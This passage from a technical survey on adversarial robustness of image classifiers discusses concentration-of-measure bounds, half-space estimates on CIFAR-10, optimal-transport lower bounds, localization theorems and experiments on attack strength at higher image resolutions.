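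Half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets under a Gaussian distribution, so this test checks the sampling and optimization errors but not the modelling error. The modelling error for photographs is unknown, but it can only make the estimate of h too high. Half-spaces are not the best choice for every distance. For a Euclidean budget of 3.16 on MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a union of balls that grew from 1.02% to 4.15%, while a half-space from the earlier method of Gilmer and colleagues grew from 1.18% to 9.73%.

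In theory, the half-space method needs on the order of n·log n/δ² images to keep the sampling error below δ. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 1%, this is about 250 million images, up to an unknown constant factor. In practice, about 1,000 points were enough to get within one percentage point of the true Gaussian value.

The earlier example of uniform points in a cube shows why a half-space can grow so slowly. A region defined by a threshold on one value grows by about 3.1 percentage points at 8/255, however many other values there are. For photographs, one such region is all pictures whose red value in the top left corner is below the threshold. The half-space that Prescott and colleagues found grew by only 1.06 points.

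A single colour value is a good choice for this distance. The standard deviation of a weighted sum with weights w is at most ‖w‖₁ times that of the most variable colour value, so no weighted sum varies more than that value relative to how much the adversary can change each.

### Ambiguous pictures

Zhang and Evans required a minimum level of ambiguity in the error region, aiming to exclude very strange classifiers, such as one that is wrong exactly when one corner of an image is dark. They measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, which contains human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

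Let p_y be the share of people who gave a picture the label y, and let c be its official label. The label uncertainty of the picture is

1 − p_c + max { p_y : y ≠ c }.

A picture's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone who labelled it chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. For example, a picture with the official label "cat" that 80% of people called a cat, 15% a dog and 5% a frog has a label uncertainty of 0.35.

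More than 80% of the test pictures score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper gives a count of about 400 pictures above 1.2, which cannot be right, since only about 200 of the 10,000 pictures score above 0.7.) For the robust classifiers that Zhang and Evans examined, the misclassified pictures had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test pictures. They therefore required an average score of at least 0.17 in the error region. They used half of the test pictures to search among unions of hypercubes and the other half to measure the result. This produced the limit of about 82% mentioned earlier, for a classifier with 8% error.

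Zhang and Evans's search also gives only an upper estimate of how much the region must grow. A better search could find an ambiguous region that grows more slowly, which would raise the limit above the 82% they describe as the most one can hope for. Replacing boxes with half-spaces had already raised the unrestricted limit from 82% to 94% at an error of about 5%.

The restriction is also fairly weak because it applies only to the average. A region meets it if one in ten of its pictures scores 1 and the others score 0.08. The mistakes of trained classifiers probably share other features, and requiring these as well could lower the limit. The 82% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what training can achieve.

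Zhang and Evans also let a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of pictures with the highest label uncertainty. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The increase would have been only to 60.7% even if the classifier had previously failed on all of those pictures. Highly ambiguous pictures therefore account for only a small part of the failures.

### Optimal transport between two classes

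Another estimate uses the labels and applies even to perfect classifiers. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are so close that the adversary can turn both into the same third picture. A classifier must give that picture a single label, so it fails on at least one of the originals. If ten cat pictures and ten horse pictures contain three such pairs, with no picture in more than one pair, every classifier fails on at least three of the 20 pictures.

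Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the best such pairing gives the exact minimum failure rate when any classifier is allowed. For two equally common classes, let C be the smallest fraction of pairs, over all pairings of one class with the other, whose two pictures the adversary cannot make identical. The smallest possible failure rate is then (1 − C)/2.

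This is a corrupted-instance risk, because the new prediction must match the original label. It can be positive for a classifier with no ordinary errors, a case the concentration theorem does not cover. The bound also applies at every budget, while the two-step theorem needs a budget above a critical value.

Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes, which for CIFAR-10 were cats and horses. When the change to each colour value was limited, the classes were so well separated that the lower bound on error was close to zero. Under a Euclidean budget, the bound rose as the budget grew, but trained classifiers always had errors above it. On CIFAR-10, robust training stopped working beyond a Euclidean budget of 1.5.

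A bound near zero for a sample does not prove that a robust classifier exists for all images of cats and horses. The best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample, so the sample minimum is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. With only a few thousand images in 3,072 dimensions, the difference could be large.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes. With three classes, the adversary may be able to turn a picture from each class into the same picture, and any classifier then misclassifies at least two of the three. The method lists all such overlaps and finds the minimum error by linear programming, but the calculation can become too large to carry out in full.

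### Current classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy it listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after allowing for stronger attacks, was 73.71%. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Its ordinary accuracy is 93.68%. Its error is therefore 6.3%, and its attack success rate is 26.3%.

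Some defences score higher under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a modified version of the same network first at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% under a stronger attack. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each picture and then smoothed it. Their network reached 74.32% under ordinary AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that averages over the randomness.

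The highest figure is 76.63%, for a randomized defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), tested with the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences. A randomized classifier can give the same image different labels, so it has no fixed error region. The network with 73.71% is therefore better to compare with estimates of h.

Prescott and colleagues did not report results for a region containing 6.3% of the pictures, but we can estimate its growth from a half-space that grew from 5.19% to 7.34% when expanded by 16/255. About halfway through that growth, the half-space would contain roughly 6.3% of the pictures, and another 8/255 would take it to about 7.3%. Concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with 6.3% error to resist attack on almost 93% of pictures, about 19 percentage points more than the best network does.

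The gap is much wider for ordinary networks. The ordinary network on RobustBench has an accuracy of 94.78%, so its error is 5.22%. At 8/255, Prescott and colleagues' half-space grows from that same measure to 6.28%, while attacks on the network succeed on nearly every picture. The network also makes fewer errors on unperturbed pictures than the most robust network, so the size of the error cannot explain the difference in their robustness.

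A small part of the remaining gap may come from perturbations that change what people see. The researchers who trained the 73.71% network showed people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test pictures on which attacks had succeeded, before and after the attack. Accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and the researchers classified 727 of these as invalid. Without those, attacks still succeed on 1,902 of the 10,000 test pictures, or 19%.

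The researchers estimated from these answers that people would reach about 90% accuracy under attack. Their extrapolation of robust training results also levels off near 90%. If the extrapolation is right, better training could close most of the gap.

The assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label is therefore only approximately correct. The half-space estimate uses no labels, so it does not depend on this assumption.

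### Regions that no learner would produce

These regions show that a robust classifier with a given error exists, but a learning algorithm may be unable to find it, as Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and Evans see this as a reason to doubt that the unrestricted limit is useful.

The objection is sound if we read 93.7% as a target for training, but it does not weaken the evidence against concentration as the cause of adversarial examples in these datasets. The theorem applies to every classifier with a given error, so if concentration forced a high adversarial risk on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it would do so for the strange ones too. One region that covers 5.22% of the pictures and grows to only 6.28% is enough to rule this out. An explanation of why trained networks fail so often must therefore refer to where their mistakes lie, and so to the labels, the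 training method or the limited number of examples.

The estimates hold only for the distances and budgets tested. At a large enough budget, every region grows to cover almost the whole distribution. For Euclidean distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 region that grew from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, so the conclusion is the same for that distance.

We also cannot tell from a single dataset whether photographs form a Lévy family, because that is a property of a sequence of spaces. We could take photographs at increasing resolution as the sequence and measure distance by the largest change in any colour value. The red value in one corner varies between pictures at every resolution. If we choose the half of the pictures in which it is lowest, many of the others are more than a small perturbation away from that half, however many pixels there are. Photographs at increasing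 resolution therefore do not form a Lévy family under this distance.

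## Distributions for which the theorem does not rule out robustness

Data can fail to be concentrated as a whole even when each class is strongly concentrated. A robust classifier may then exist, but any classifier that misclassifies a few per cent of a class is still vulnerable throughout that class.

### Two distant Gaussian classes

Take again two equally common Gaussian clusters, now in 10,000 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres 100 apart. The first coordinate is 0 at one centre and 100 at the other. Two random inputs from the same cluster are about 141 apart, and two from different clusters are about 173 apart.

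The half-space of points with first coordinate at most 50 has measure exactly 1/2. Enlarging it by 47 still leaves 99.9% of the second cluster outside, so α(47) is at least 0.499, while α(53) is below 0.002. The drop comes at half the separation because Gaussian clusters always overlap slightly. Any set of measure at least 1/2 contains at least a fraction Φ(−50) ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ of each cluster, and enlarging even that small a part of a cluster by 50 covers at least half of the cluster.

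For sets with slightly less than half the probability, the distance is almost twice as long. The points with first coordinate at most 3 make up 49.9% of the data, and enlarging this set by 94 adds only about 0.1 percentage points. (The figure of almost 100 given earlier for this example applies to such sets and not to α itself.)

A classifier with its boundary at 50 is extremely robust. If the true label is the cluster an input came from, its corrupted-instance risk at budget b is Φ(b − 50), which is below 10⁻²³ at b = 40. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that no classifier does better at any budget below 50. The proof pairs inputs from the two classes, as in the method of Bhagoji and colleagues. If we slide the second cluster 2b towards the first, the two densities overlap in an area of 2Φ(b − 50). The adversary can pair up this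 share of the inputs and move both members of each pair to the same point, where any classifier mislabels at least one of them. At budgets of 50 or more, the best possible risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to prove that a flat boundary is optimal for two Gaussian classes, even when one class is more common. The slow growth of half-spaces helps the defender in this case.

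The robust classifier is also easy to learn. If we average 1,000 examples from each class, the boundary midway between the two averages lies at a distance of almost exactly 50 from each centre.

If a classifier errs on 1% of the first cluster, a budget of 4.65 brings at least 99% of that cluster within reach of a mistake, as with a single Gaussian. The second cluster may be unaffected. A classifier can keep half of the first cluster safe at budget 40 only if its error there is below about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁰. The boundary at 50 meets this condition, but a classifier with any measurable error inside the cluster does not.

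### Localized distributions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, looked for a condition on the data that determines whether a robust classifier exists. They call a distribution q on n-dimensional space concentrated if some set S satisfies

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C·exp(−λn)

for a small δ, a constant C and a rate λ > 0. In a later paper, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024), they renamed this property "localized" to distinguish it from concentration of measure. The definition of localization involves volume but no distance.

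Their first theorem states that robustness requires localization. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and some classifier has corrupted-instance risk at most δ at Euclidean budget b. Then, for at least one class, a set of volume at most C·exp(−nb) contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of the class's probability mass, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

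To prove this, we choose a class whose own risk is at most δ. Its safe inputs lie in the core of the region with its label, meaning the points in the region at least b from its edge. If the region has the same volume as a ball of radius r, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality shows that the core has at most the volume of a ball of radius r − b. The core therefore fills at most a fraction (1 − b/r)ⁿ of the region, which is at most exp(−nb) because r ≤ 1.

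Pal and colleagues also assume that no perturbation takes an input outside the ball, so all inputs must lie within 1 − b of the centre, in a set with at most exp(−nb) of the ball's volume. Every distribution that meets this assumption is therefore already localized at rate b, whether or not a robust classifier exists, and the theorem improves only the constant C.

The 2024 paper avoids this problem. Its inputs may lie anywhere in the unit cube, and the adversary may replace up to b of the n values with anything between 0 and 1. If a label occupies a share V of the cube, Talagrand's inequality implies that the points more than b changes from any other label have volume at most exp(−b²/n)/(1 − V). All safe inputs of that class lie among these points, so concentration of the uniform distribution on the cube forces a robustly classified class into a small volume. With n = 150,528, V at most 1/2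 and b equal to 1% of n, that volume is at most 6 parts in 10 million. When one label occupies almost the whole cube, 1 − V is tiny and the bound barely restricts that class.

Pal and colleagues infer that ImageNet photographs are localized, because people still recognize them after a few pixels change. They note that nobody knows the values of the parameters.

### Separation between classes

Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because photographs of cats and dogs could occupy the same small set. The second 2023 theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose that at least a fraction 1 − δ of each class k lies in a set S_k, and that at most a fraction η of class k lies within distance 2b of the union of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ + η at budget b.

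This classifier gives the label k to every point that is within b of S_k but not within b of any other class's set. If an input in S_k is more than 2b from all the other sets, then after a move of length b it is still within b of S_k and more than b from the others, so it keeps its label.

The proof never uses the volume of S_k, so separation alone is enough for robustness. For the two Gaussian clusters, we can choose the set of points with first coordinate at most 3 and the set with first coordinate at least 97, both of which have infinite volume. At budget 47, δ and η are each 0.135%, so the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 0.27%, compared with a true minimum of 0.135%.

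Pal and colleagues suggest that another construction might need a separation of only b instead of 2b. This is impossible in general. If each class is a single point and the two points are 1.5b apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, and every classifier fails on at least one class. Pal and colleagues also argue that image classes are separated because a small change does not turn a dog into a cat. That supports a separation of b but not 2b, because the adversary may be able to change two pictures into the same intermediate picture even when it can't change one into the other.

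They also construct an example on the sphere in which one class is strongly concentrated and a robust classifier still exists. The first class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point, with the angle from that point uniformly distributed. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the classifier's boundary is the border between the two regions. An adversary who can move inputs by an angle of 0.01 succeeds on 10% of the first class. In 100 dimensions, the first class's region covers less than 10⁻⁹⁹ of the sphere, so the adversary reaches hardly any of the second class until it can move inputs by nearly a right angle. This agrees with the concentration theorem, which allows exponentially small error regions to grow slowly.

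Human vision is imperfect but seems robust to small changes, which suggests that photographs are not concentrated at such budgets. The direct estimates of h also indicate this. Pal and colleagues instead take the robustness as a sign of slack in the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues, but the bound h(ε, b) is the best possible for any given distribution.

### The bounded-density theorem

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the probability density of class c on the unit cube never exceeds U_c, and that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube. The share of class c that is correctly classified and more than b from any other label is then at most

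U_c·exp(−πb²)/(2πb).

This is the concentration bound for the cube, with the corrected exponent, multiplied by U_c because the class can be up to U_c times as dense as the uniform distribution. For U_c = 1 and a budget of 1, less than 1% of the class is safe in any dimension.

Localization makes this bound useless. If nearly all of a class lies in a volume of exp(−λn), its density must reach about exp(λn) somewhere. The bound then falls below 1 only when the distance b exceeds roughly √(λn/π). For λ = 0.8 and n = 3,072, this threshold is about 28, while two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart.

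If the images lie on a surface with fewer than n dimensions, the density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every value, so that the data fill some volume. But with noise of up to 8/255 in either direction around a surface of few dimensions, the density can still be about 16ⁿ, which corresponds to λ = 2.8. The bound is then informative only when the budget is almost the full diameter of the cube.

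They also proved that enlarging a picture by replacing each pixel with a k × k block of identical pixels multiplies the Euclidean length needed to fool every possible classifier by exactly k. The enlargement multiplies n by k², so the required mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change per value, b²/n, stays the same. If all n values were independent instead, the required length would stay constant as n grew and the MSE would fall like 1/n, as in any normal Lévy family with distances scaled in this way.

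Adversarially trained networks followed the pattern for identical pixels. On MNIST digits enlarged from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and then 112 × 112, the perturbations that fooled them doubled in length at each step. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew, although the limit for the best possible classifier did not change.

### How much volume image classes fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localization in image datasets by shrinking the same pictures to several resolutions. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 artificial pictures from ten image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

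For each class, they found the principal components of the pictures and took the smallest box aligned with these directions that contains every picture. They then computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. The table gives the average λ over classes, and the value for each whole dataset at the highest of these resolutions.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
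| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The average VegSeed class has the same λ at 32 × 32 as a cube with sides of 0.45, and at 96 × 96 as a cube with sides of 0.054. The bounded-density theorem is vacuous at these values. For VegSeed at 64 × 64, it does not rule out robustness until the MSE exceeds about 0.58. Turning a picture completely grey requires an MSE of at most 0.25, and actual attacks need less than 0.001.

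The rise in λ with resolution is harder to interpret. At 96 × 96, each picture has 27,648 values, and 300 photographs of one kind of seed span at most 299 directions, so their box has no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each VegSeed photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, and altered the other datasets similarly. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. The size of the box in the remaining directions depends on these alterations as much as on the seeds.

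Even 30,000 independent photographs would be too few at this resolution. In any direction fixed beforehand, a new picture falls outside the range of the first 30,000 with probability 2/30,001. Across 27,648 directions, it falls outside in 1.8 of them on average, so the box may miss most new pictures. A slightly larger box would fix this, and making every side 20% longer lowers λ by only 0.18.

Fitting the directions to the same pictures has a larger effect, because it picks out directions in which the sample varies too little by chance. For independent Gaussian data, the standard formula for random covariance matrices implies that this raises λ by about 0.03 at 32 × 32 and 0.39 at 96 × 96. Using a box also causes an error in the other direction, because the box encloses empty corners and can make a class look larger than it is.

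Correlation between neighbouring pixels also shrinks the volume, and this correlation increases with resolution. In a Gaussian model where correlation decays exponentially with distance along rows and columns, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours at 32 × 32 rises to about 0.97 at 96 × 96, because the neighbours are closer together. This change alone raises λ by about 1. Together with the fitting effect, it would explain nearly all of the rise of 1.4 in Food-30 and ResynthDB, but not the rise of 2.1 in VegSeed.

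The values for whole datasets also suggest that most of the localization has little to do with classes. In ResynthDB at 96 × 96, λ is 2.46 for all pictures together and 2.70 for an average class.

### Localization without robustness, and with concentration

The uniform distribution on a cube with side length a < 1 is localized at rate ln(1/a). Pal and colleagues point out that under Hamming distance its concentration function is at most 2·exp(−b²/n) for every a. Localized distributions can therefore form a normal Lévy family.

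With a = 0.054, this cube has the same λ as VegSeed at 96 × 96. Localizing the distribution this way multiplies all Euclidean lengths by a, so the perturbation budget needed to go from an error of 1% to an adversarial risk of 99% falls from 1.86 to 0.10. If we instead split the probability equally between two such cubes in opposite corners of the unit cube, the distribution is almost as localized, but α stays at 1/2 until b reaches 89% of the unit cube's diameter.

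Localization violates the assumptions of the bounded-density theorem. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues makes no assumption about volume, and it applies to the small cube without any weakening. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that localization violates the assumptions of the impossibility results based on concentration, which is true of the first theorem but not the second.

Robust classification can also be impossible when the classes are localized. If the small cube is split into two classes at the midpoint of one coordinate, each class is half as wide as the cube in that coordinate. An adversary who can change that coordinate by 0.014, which is less than four brightness levels out of 255, can therefore make the two classes indistinguishable, so that no classifier does better than guessing.

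Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data on a flat subspace, which has zero volume, so the data are as localized as possible. The trained networks have adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the subspace, in directions along which the data never vary. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the networks robust to these perturbations, so the weakness comes from training rather than the data.

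### Attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also trained 192 networks on their three datasets, at resolutions of 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400. They tested each of four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising of the input. For each network, they found the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table compares the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, with the MSE converted to Euclidean length.

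| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 | MSE at 400 × 400 | Fall in MSE | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The number of values per picture rises 39-fold between these resolutions. At the 1/n rate of a normal Lévy family, the MSE would fall 39-fold and the length would stay constant. If the pixels were only enlarged, the MSE would stay constant and the length would rise 6.25-fold. The measurements lie between these two cases. Part of VegSeed's large fall in MSE comes from a change of architecture, because a different network was the most robust at 64 × 64. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at both resolutions, the MSE fell 5.6-fold on both VegSeed and Food-30.

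At 64 × 64, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label needed about 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted attacks. At 400 × 400, the ratio was lower for VegSeed and Food-30, as the theorem on targeted attacks predicts, but slightly higher for ResynthDB.

Concentration of the photographs themselves cannot explain the trend. A perturbation changes a picture's average brightness by at most the square root of its MSE, whatever the resolution. At the MSE that fooled the best Food-30 network at 400 × 400, this limit is 0.0075, or about two brightness levels out of 255. Fooling a classifier that is wrong only on the darkest 5% of pictures, ranked by average brightness, would therefore take the same MSE at every resolution. So the earlier conclusion that photographs at increasing resolution do not form a Lévy family also holds for Euclidean distance divided by √n, as long as the photographs differ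 in average brightness.

The networks themselves are another possible explanation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) argues that higher resolution should make image classification more robust, because neighbouring pixels become more correlated. But it proves that in many standard architectures, before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows like √n. If the entries are similar in size, the gradient's Euclidean length stays constant. A perturbation of fixed length then changes the output by about the same amount at every resolution, while the perturbation's MSE falls like 1/n. A normal Lévy family has the same rate, so even a 39-fold fall would not have been evidence of concentration.

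The adversary also has more perturbations to choose from at higher resolution. One of the four architectures resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before passing it to a fixed image encoder, CLIP. Although the encoder's input is always the same size, the MSE the adversary needed on VegSeed without any defence fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. A likely reason is that a 64 × 64 picture cannot contain the fine patterns the encoder is most sensitive to.

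The amount of training data may matter too. The VegSeed networks learned from about 240 photographs per class at every resolution, although the number of values per picture rose 39-fold. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, robust performance depended mainly on the amount of training data. They also found that directions along which the data vary only slightly can help an ordinary classifier generalize. A robust classifier cannot use these directions, because a small perturbation can change what they indicate.
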